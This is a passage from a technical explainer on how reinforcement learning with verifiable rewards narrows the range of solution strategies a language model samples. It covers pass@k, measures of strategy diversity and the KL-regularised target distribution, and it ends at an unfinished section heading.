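# Mode concentration in language models trained by reinforcement learning: why repeated sampling keeps trying one strategy

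## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Mode concentration is the movement of a language model's probability onto a few ways of solving each problem during training. It appears when developers train a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with a known result or programming tasks with a test suite. The trained model is right more often on its first attempt, but its later attempts tend to repeat the first, so a problem that needs a different method may stay unsolved no matter how many times the model tries.

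A *strategy* is the method underlying a solution, regardless of wording or notation. A *mode* is a cluster of outputs that share a strategy and together have a noticeable share of the model's probability. Researchers also call mode concentration "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse". The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong and the mark serves as the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLVR as the method of choice for drawing out reasoning abilities in large language models, so its side effects affect much of current practice.

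### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The sampling software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

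π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *policy*. The weight of a strategy is the total probability of all the answers that use it. A real model has too many possible answers to compute this sum exactly, but the fraction of sampled answers that use the strategy gives an estimate.

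The *temperature* T controls how random the draws are. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At temperatures near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token, so the draws are nearly identical. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's own distribution.

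*Independent sampling* means drawing repeatedly from the same prompt and changing only the random seed, so no draw has access to the others. If one strategy has 90% of the probability, about nine in ten draws will use it, even after the first fifty draws have all tried it and failed.

### Counting success over many attempts

The standard measure for repeated draws is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single draw solves a given problem with probability p, all k independent draws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

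pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem with p = 0.02 has a pass@10 of about 0.18 and a pass@100 of about 0.87.

In practice p is unknown. The obvious move is to draw some answers, take the fraction that are correct, and put that fraction into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. They instead drew n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

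1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k, taken from the n samples, that contain no correct answer. Each such batch is itself a fair draw of k independent answers, which is why the estimate is right on average. Suppose one answer in ten is correct and k is 5. Half of all batches of five include the correct answer, so the estimator gives 0.5. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

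Chen and colleagues applied the measure to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The researchers also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. A single attempt should be the model's safest guess, but a hundred attempts are more likely to include a correct solution if they vary.

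*Coverage* is pass@k at large k averaged over a set of problems, which is the share of problems that the model solves given many attempts. It needs a realistic limit on k because any model that gives every sequence some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, as *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Coverage also depends on the checker, because in mathematics a wrong argument can produce the right final number, and more draws make this more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Of the 25 such questions that their base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for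 the model after reinforcement learning. On the much harder AIME24 competition problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six after reinforcement learning. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses inflate coverage somewhat on AIME24.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of several training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages, describes the common order. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the network to predict the next token, so the resulting model continues a text rather than answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and then RLVR.

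*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented reasoning model trained in these stages, in this order. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has since added another stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains separate specialist models by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards trains a single model to match the specialists' output distributions. Some researchers skip fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Here, *base model* means the model that reinforcement learning starts from, whether or not it was fine-tuned first.

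### One training step

The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt, GRPO draws a group of G complete answers, or *rollouts*, from the current policy. The checker gives each a reward R of 1 or 0. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, compare a mathematical answer with a reference solution by means of a symbolic algebra package, and run test cases on code. GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*:

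Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout takes on the advantage of the whole. The optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with positive advantage likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved beyond a set ratio to its old value, which keeps single updates small.

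Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the direction of the first update from a fresh group is the average push towards the correct rollouts minus the average push towards the wrong ones. The update's strength is σ, which equals √(c(G − c))/G when c of the G rollouts are correct. It is therefore greatest when the group is evenly split and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. The chance of a group with zero update is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a rollout is correct.

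Silent groups, which yield no update, are common. Bay and Yearick used published data on how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 tries. An average of 44% of the problems would yield no update with groups of eight, and 17% still would with groups of 64.

Later methods change parts of this procedure. Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. DAPO discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples replacements. Ettinger and colleagues make both changes.

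An optional ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write the penalised reward as

R − β log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ).

The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained policy is from the base model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that distance is penalised. GRPO originally put the penalty directly into the training loss instead of the reward; *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question. Many recipes now set β to zero. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and report that dropping the penalty allowed freer updates without destabilising training. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) also keep β at zero in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, to isolate the effect of the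 reward.

### Two problems and three strategies

An example with invented numbers shows how this training can raise pass@1 and lower coverage at the same time. A model knows three strategies, A, B and C, and chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It uses the same probabilities for two problems because they look alike. Only A can solve problem 1, and it succeeds 80% of the time. Problem 2 can be solved only with C, which succeeds 20% of the time. Most of the training problems resemble problem 1, and training moves the probabilities to 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. Training doesn't change how often each strategy succeeds once chosen.

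| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, pass@1 | 0.48 | 0.792 |
| Problem 2, pass@1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Problem 1, pass@64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Problem 2, pass@64 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Average pass@64 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The trained model does better on a single attempt. By the fourth, the two are about level, with the untrained model averaging 0.502 and the trained model 0.499, and the untrained model leads after that. More draws then add almost nothing on problem 1, so the difference comes from problem 2. The untrained model needs 35 draws for an even chance of solving problem 2, while the trained model needs nearly 3,500. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts.

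Average pass@1 does not show any of this. If both problems had a success probability of 0.25, 64 draws would almost certainly solve both. But the 0.25 is an average over one fairly easy problem and one hard one, so average pass@64 before training is 0.86.

A KL penalty would not necessarily have stopped the shift either. If the answers within each strategy keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence of the new weights from the old is about 0.46. With a β of 0.04, the penalty in the penalised reward above would be about 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.15 in average reward.

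The trained model can also still carry out C, and if it starts with C, it solves problem 2 on one attempt in five, as before. Training has made it less likely to start with C, and drawing 64 samples from an unchanged prompt does little to offset this.

### When one success in many is enough

A person who wants one reply from a chatbot would choose the trained model, but its loss at 64 attempts matters when a program can pick out the one answer that works. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof mechanically, and a test suite does much the same for code, so 63 failures use only computing time. Brown and colleagues, using 2024 models, drew 250 samples for each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The share of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%.

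Repeated sampling loses most of its benefit without such a checker. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 on competition-style mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they had to select one answer, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Neither method could pick out the rare correct answers. Varied attempts are therefore most useful in theorem proving, where the checker is exact and, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, some harder theorems may be provable only through rare derivations.

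Rare successes also matter during training, because GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if it appears among the rollouts. For problem 2 in the example, with eight rollouts per group, about one group in seven contains a success under the old weights and about one in six hundred under the new ones. Even with 64 rollouts per group, only about one group in eighty would contain a success under the new weights. DAPO avoids wasted updates by discarding silent groups, but problem 2 then drops out of training until a rollout happens to succeed.

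## Telling different strategies from different wording

To find out whether training has narrowed a model's strategies, researchers need a rule for when two solutions use different ones. Comparing the text alone is unreliable, because solutions that share a strategy can be worded differently. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One solution puts the coefficients into the quadratic formula and simplifies line by line, while another uses the same formula but goes straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2. These two share a strategy, whereas a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different one.

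Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, use the term *approach-level diversity* for variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Under their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural set-up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
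- the representational viewpoint, such as placing a figure in coordinates or reasoning about its lines and angles.

Differences in wording, notation, layout or length are only *surface-level diversity*.

One of their examples is a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The task is to find the length of CD, which bisects the angle at C and meets AB at D. Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved this in 6 of 32 attempts. All six solutions first divide AB in the ratio 15 to 12, which gives AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then apply a standard formula for the length of an angle bisector, one applies Stewart's theorem and one applies the law of cosines, and all six get CD² = 160. The four that use the bisector formula differ in headings, notation and detail but take the same approach.

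The sample also lacks the shortest solution. Four of the six include the observation that the triangle is right-angled, although two of those put the right angle at the wrong corner, and none uses it. The right angle is at B, so the Pythagorean theorem gives CD² = 12² + 4² = 160 in one line.

### What the usual measures pick up

*Token entropy* is the measure of variety that takes the least compute. It is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in the sampled answers. The entropy at each position is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

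Two invented cases show how token entropy can mislead. Suppose a model always follows the same plan, but at ten points it is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "hence". Its entropy at each of those points is about 1.1 nats, and it can produce 59,049 different texts, all with one strategy. Now suppose a model picks between two strategies with its first token, at even odds, and that token determines the other 499. Its entropy averaged over all 500 tokens is only 0.0014 nats, even though it uses both strategies equally often. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about real models: frequent low-level tokens dominate the average, so a model can be predictable word by word and still vary its plans.

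Token entropy can rise while a model's answers become more alike. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR, using 32 answers per question. In ProRL, a model that went through unusually long reinforcement learning, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO showed the same pattern, but both measures fell in three other models. Final answers should converge when only one is correct, so these figures don't directly measure whether the models' strategies became more alike.

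In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted strategies by using language models to summarise and group the solutions. The training method that ended with the highest token entropy was not the one that found the most strategies. The comparison is loose, because they tracked entropy on one version of the model and counted strategies on another.

High entropy over whole answers may only mean that the model fails in many ways, because there are vastly more wrong answers than right ones. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Illusion of Diversity* and propose counting only correct answers. Two phrasings of one argument would still count as two answers, so Fu and colleagues measure strategies separately.

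Other measures compare finished solutions with each other. *N-gram distance* is the share of runs of n consecutive words that appear in only one of two solutions. For *embedding distance*, a neural network turns each solution into a vector, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. *Distinct equations* is the number of unique equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations.

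Lee and colleagues trace the failures of n-gram and embedding distance to two causes. One is scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions to a problem share regardless of approach, such as the division of AB in the triangle problem. They scored each solution by how commonly its words appear across the correct solutions to the same problem, and the median over problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both distance measures were much worse at separating approaches.

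The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These edits moved solutions with the same approach further apart than unedited solutions with different approaches. Counting equations has a similar problem. One of the triangle solutions contains 5x + 4x = 9 and another contains 5k + 4k = 9, and a program that compares equations as written would count these as two different equations.

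Embedding distance is also a weak measure of differences in meaning outside mathematics. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar pairs of open-ended chatbot answers were in meaning. The similarity between whole-answer embeddings had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings. When the same embedding model compared the answers sentence by sentence, the correlation was 0.606. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, and a single vector for a whole answer can hide differences in what they say about it.

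### Checking the labels against people

People can apply the definition fairly consistently in algebra, but much less so in geometry or in counting and probability. Lee and colleagues assembled 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and judged that half of the pairs shared an approach. They had 17 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, label the pairs as "same" or "different", with two annotators to a pair. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs overall. They agreed on 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, while two annotators who guessed would agree about 50% of the time.

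The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and then tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as a judge. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. It got 2 of the 64 pairs wrong where both annotators had agreed, and 10 of the 16 where they had disagreed, so the judge is reliable only on clear cases.

Lee and colleagues count approaches in a larger sample by having GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to a problem into groups. In early trials, the model tended to separate solutions that differed only in notation or extra checking steps, so they instructed it to merge groups when the distinction was unclear. Their counts are therefore probably underestimates.

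### One approach against two, and two against three

Lee and colleagues used these labels to test the measures on real solutions from three base models. Each trial compared two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, where one set covered one more approach than the other. A measure passed if it gave the more varied set the higher score, so random guessing would pass half the time.

All the measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. This includes a measure that uses a language model to break solutions into steps before comparing them. The same was true with other embedding models and on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems.

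For measures that average over pairs, part of the drop comes from how many pairs mix approaches. Four solutions form six pairs. No pairs mix approaches if all four solutions share one, four do if the solutions split evenly between two approaches, five do with three approaches, and all six do with four. Going from one approach to two therefore changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one. A measure that classified every pair correctly would still pass every trial, but with a noisy measure, chance differences in wording easily outweigh the change in a single pair.

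Embeddings can do better when calibrated against human labels. Fu and colleagues removed the final answers from the solutions, grouped what remained by embedding distance, and set the cut-off using pairs that two annotators with mathematical training had labelled. On held-out pairs, the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. Training on an uncalibrated distance is riskier. When Lee and colleagues rewarded models for surface variety during training, the number of approaches still fell.

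### How many approaches appear among sixteen correct answers

Lee and colleagues then counted approaches before and after GRPO. Their measure, *approach coverage*, is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct answers to a problem. Only correct answers count, so a model cannot score higher just by being right more often. They drew 64 answers per problem, kept the correct ones, and averaged the number of distinct approaches over all possible batches of 16, as the pass@k estimator averages over batches of k. Suppose 38 of 40 correct answers use one approach and 2 use another. A batch of 16 always contains the common approach and contains the rare one with probability 0.65, so coverage is 1.65.

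They trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training ran for 100 steps unless the table gives another length.

| Model and condition | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, average of three training runs | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 steps | 2.30 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 2.13 | 1.79 |
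| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.96 | 1.76 |

Over the same 100 steps, pass@1 on OlympiadBench rose from 15% to 28% for the 3B model and from 19% to 37% for the 7B model. The loss of approaches is well established for the 3B model, since it appears in repeated runs and under a second judge. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker because it comes from a single run, in which coverage fell by 0.20. The standard deviation between runs of the 3B model was 0.09.

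Models use few distinct approaches even before training. Lee and colleagues used only problems for which a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out at least three distinct approaches, yet the base models used only about two across 16 correct answers. Many problems have fewer than three workable approaches. By the same test, only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K had at least three, compared with about a third of those in MATH and nearly half of those in OlympiadBench.

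Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if every version of the 3B model, including the base model, produced at least 16 correct answers. This filter makes the counts comparable, but it leaves out hard problems, where a rare strategy may be the only one that works.

Fu and colleagues also found low counts on 441 of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test set, which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model often solved after GRPO. On average, eight correct answers to a problem contained 2.31 strategies, and the most common strategy accounted for 68% of the answers. Yeo and colleagues used a relative measure. For each problem, they pooled the successful strategies found by any of the training methods they compared. On average, 32 answers from the model trained with GRPO covered about 52% of the pool, compared with 62% for the model trained with their own method. The absolute numbers are not comparable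 between groups because each group distinguishes strategies differently. *DyJR* (2026) also includes coherent but wrong attempts, so it counts the strategies a model tries, whether or not they work.

In formal languages, strategies can be labeled without a judge. In Lean, for example, a program can read off the tactic that opens each attempt. For SQL, the language of database queries, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, derived the strategy from the structure of the query, so joining two tables and filtering through a nested query count as different strategies. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real databases, two training methods had almost the same pass@128, at 73.7% and 74.8%, but the first produced 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the second 9.1. Methods with similar pass@k can therefore differ greatly in how many strategies they produce.

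Moussa and colleagues also checked which of the base model's correct strategies still appeared after training. Only 34–39% did with GRPO and three related methods. Some of this loss comes from sampling, since a second batch of 128 answers from the base model would also miss some of its rarest strategies. But their own method kept 62% under the same conditions, so sampling cannot explain most of the gap between the methods.

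### Whether covering more approaches helps

Lee and colleagues tested the value of variety directly. For each problem, they took several workable plans and had a model write solutions following each plan. They then built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that followed one, two or four plans. The average quality of a single solution was the same in every set, so any difference came from the mix of plans.

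Sets of solutions with more approaches did better for all three models tested. With 16 solutions, going from one approach to four raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 69.3% to 77.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 81.7% to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 83.9% to 89.2% for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, eight solutions over four approaches (70.4%) did slightly better than 16 with a single approach. Majority-vote accuracy also rose, for Llama from 45.0% to 57.4% with 16 solutions. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the plans itself.

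Spreading attempts evenly across approaches never gives a lower pass@k on average than using one randomly chosen approach for every attempt. The direction of this result was therefore never in doubt, and the experiment mainly shows how large the benefit is. Suppose a problem has two approaches, one of which works half the time and the other never. A model that picks one at random and uses it for all four attempts has a 0.47 chance of success, while a model that makes two attempts with each has a 0.75 chance.

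In this example, four attempts with the approach that works would succeed 94% of the time, so it does not show that spreading attempts beats using the best approach. Reinforcement learning reinforces approaches that succeed often in training, so the approach a trained model uses most should usually be better than a random pick. Variety helps on the problems where that approach is the wrong choice.

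The model must also be able to carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write three versions of the same approach in different formats. The copy trained on different approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternatives. On 30 problems where a stronger model could carry out several approaches but Qwen3-4B could not, the gain was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

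### Comparison with human solvers

None of these counts measures how many strategies a problem has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used human solutions as a reference in *Beyond Accuracy*. For 80 problems from American mathematics competitions, they sorted the solutions on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online forum, into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They then asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem in as many distinct ways as possible within one response.

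| Model | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the AoPS strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |

All four solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for a single solution, so a model can have near-perfect accuracy and still use a limited range of methods. The gap to the human solutions was widest in geometry.

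The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the forum pools the work of many people and each model gave one response per problem. Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not in the forum's solutions, for a total of 225. The human solutions were public, so the models may have seen some in training. Because Yang and colleagues did not test the same models before reinforcement learning, their results cannot show how much of any model's shortfall comes from that stage.

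The totals also depend on the coding scheme. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green ones. Some people on the forum add the leftover cube to the top and count arrangements of all nine, which gives 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. Others split the count by the colour of the leftover cube and add 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that use too many of one colour. Yang and colleagues put this in the same category as the split by colour, but other coders might have called it a third strategy.

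Each repeated run added fewer new strategies. On a subset of 20 problems, the four models together had produced 144 distinct strategies after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. After the third run, Gemini, the best of them, had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

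## What the training objective asks for when several strategies are correct

Reinforcement learning could make a model use fewer strategies either because policies with few strategies score higher on the training objective, or because the updates lead to such policies even though they score no higher. Examining the optimum, the policy that scores highest on the objective, helps to distinguish these explanations.

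### Without a penalty, only correctness counts

With the KL coefficient β at zero, the objective for a prompt is the average reward. With a right-or-wrong checker, this equals the total probability of the correct answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct answers y.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that this is the same quantity as pass@1. Only the total probability of correct answers matters, so a policy can divide that probability among them in any way without changing its score. Lochab and colleagues proved that every policy that gives only correct answers is a global maximum. If strategies A, B and C each always solve a problem, a policy that always uses A scores 1, and so does a policy that uses each a third of the time. Likewise, two policies that are right 40% of the time score the same, even if one uses a single strategy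 and the other uses ten.

Always using A costs nothing on this problem, but it lowers coverage on problems that need another strategy.

An entropy bonus would break the tie. Lochab and colleagues add τ times the policy's entropy to the objective and argue that, for small τ, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact optimum, in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(R/τ). Wrong answers therefore keep some probability at any τ above zero, and there are so many of them that τ must be tiny for their combined share to be negligible. Each correct text also gets the same probability, so a strategy with more possible wordings gets more in total.

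### The target distribution

With β above zero, the objective has exactly one optimum. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_base(y) ).

The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

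R(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(R(y)/β) × exp(−(λ + β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every answer, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With Z as the normalising constant, the optimum is

p_β(y) = π_base(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. It is the *target distribution* of the penalised objective, and it is a Gibbs distribution. It can also be read as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) in place of the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* favours this reading because plain reward maximisation leads to "distribution collapse". That argument concerns rewards that capture human preferences. If such a reward gives every answer a different score, the only optimal policy without a penalty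 is to repeat the top-scoring answer.

Suppose a base model solves a problem with strategy A in 18% of its answers and with strategy B in 2%, and gets the other 80% wrong. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the target depends on β as follows.

| | Correct, using A | Correct, using B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
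| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

As β shrinks, the probability of wrong answers falls to zero, and the probabilities of the correct ones all grow by the same factor. Kruszewski and colleagues proved that the limit is the *filtered* base model, which is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Problems that the base model rarely solves need a smaller β to approach this limit. If only one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is correct, the target is still wrong 31% of the time at β = 0.1, but almost never at β = 0.04.

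### Equal and unequal rewards

Dividing the target probabilities of two answers cancels Z. GX-Chen and colleagues use the resulting formula to work out how concentrated the target is:

log( p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) ) = log( π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β.

If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the base model. In the table, A and B stay at 9 to 1 in every row, and no choice of β changes this ratio. *SAGE* (2026) also concludes from the formula that strategies rare in the base model stay suppressed, because the reward only multiplies the base model's probabilities.

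Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that the optimal GRPO policy with a KL penalty depends on the right-or-wrong reward, the base model's probabilities and summary statistics of the previous policy. Two correct answers to the same prompt differ only in their base probabilities, so GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group also leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model.

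The formula preserves the base model's ratio between correct answers, which can differ from the ratio in which the model tries the strategies. If the base model tries A twice as often as B, and A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, it produces eight correct answers with A for every one with B. At low β, the target therefore uses A eight times as often as B.

Unequal rewards have a much larger effect, because the gap between them is divided by β and then exponentiated. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A gap of 0.1 multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by only 1.28.

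A pure right-or-wrong reward gives every correct answer the same score, but developers can introduce differences by accident. Suppose they set β = 0.001 and deduct 0.01 from the reward for long solutions, and only the solutions that use A are long. B is then about 2,400 times as likely as A under the target, although A was 9 times as likely as B under the base model.

When two answers have different rewards, β determines which is more likely in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-reward answer was more likely under the reference policy. Their log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95 respectively, so by the formula the two answers are equally likely in the target at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10.

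*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the base model can give keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be too small to prevent collapse in practice. In the example with the length deduction, A has a probability of about 0.0004, so a user would need about 1,700 samples for an even chance of seeing it once.

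### The link to reverse KL

The penalised objective also measures how far a policy is from the target. The KL divergence from the policy to the target is

KL(π ‖ p_β) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p_β(y) ).

Substituting the formula for p_β gives

KL(π ‖ p_β) = Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) − R(y)/β ] + log Z = −J(π)/β + log Z.

Since Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising this divergence. The divergence is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the model's own answers, whereas the *forward* KL, KL(p_β ‖ π), averages over the target's answers.

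A model can leave out strategies and still have a low reverse KL. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, reverse KL penalises a model only where the model places probability, so an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. Leaving out a strategy raises reverse KL only indirectly, by making the remaining answers more likely than they are in the target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates this increase exactly for a target made of separate modes. A model that reproduces one mode perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL of −log w, where w is the weight of the mode it kept. If the target gives A 90% of the probability and B 10%, the reverse KL is 0.105 for a model that keeps only A and 2.30 for one that keeps only B.

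Multiplying these penalties by β converts them into units of reward. With β = 0.04, a model that drops B loses 0.004, the same as getting one more answer in 240 wrong. A model that drops one of two equally common strategies loses 0.028. As β approaches zero, both penalties vanish, and the objective again favors no mix of correct strategies over another.

An example from Kruszewski and colleagues shows how the two directions of KL divergence rank imperfect models. A problem has three possible answers, and the first and third are correct. The base model gives all three about equally often, so the filtered target is an even split between the two correct ones. The table computes reverse KL against the target at β = 0.1, because with the filtered target it would be infinite for any model that can give a wrong answer.

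| Probabilities of the three answers | Share correct | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 66% | 0.42 | 2.98 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 90% | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 90% | 1.67 | 1.31 |

Forward KL is lowest for the model that is wrong a third of the time, because that model gives both correct answers equally often. Reverse KL is lowest for the second model. It is also much lower for the third model than for the first, even though the third almost never gives one of the correct answers.

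The link to reverse KL holds for the exact penalised reward, which practical algorithms only approximate. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL to the base model by accident. Kruszewski and colleagues write that when β is zero, nothing in the objective protects diversity.

### Whether the target or the divergence is at fault

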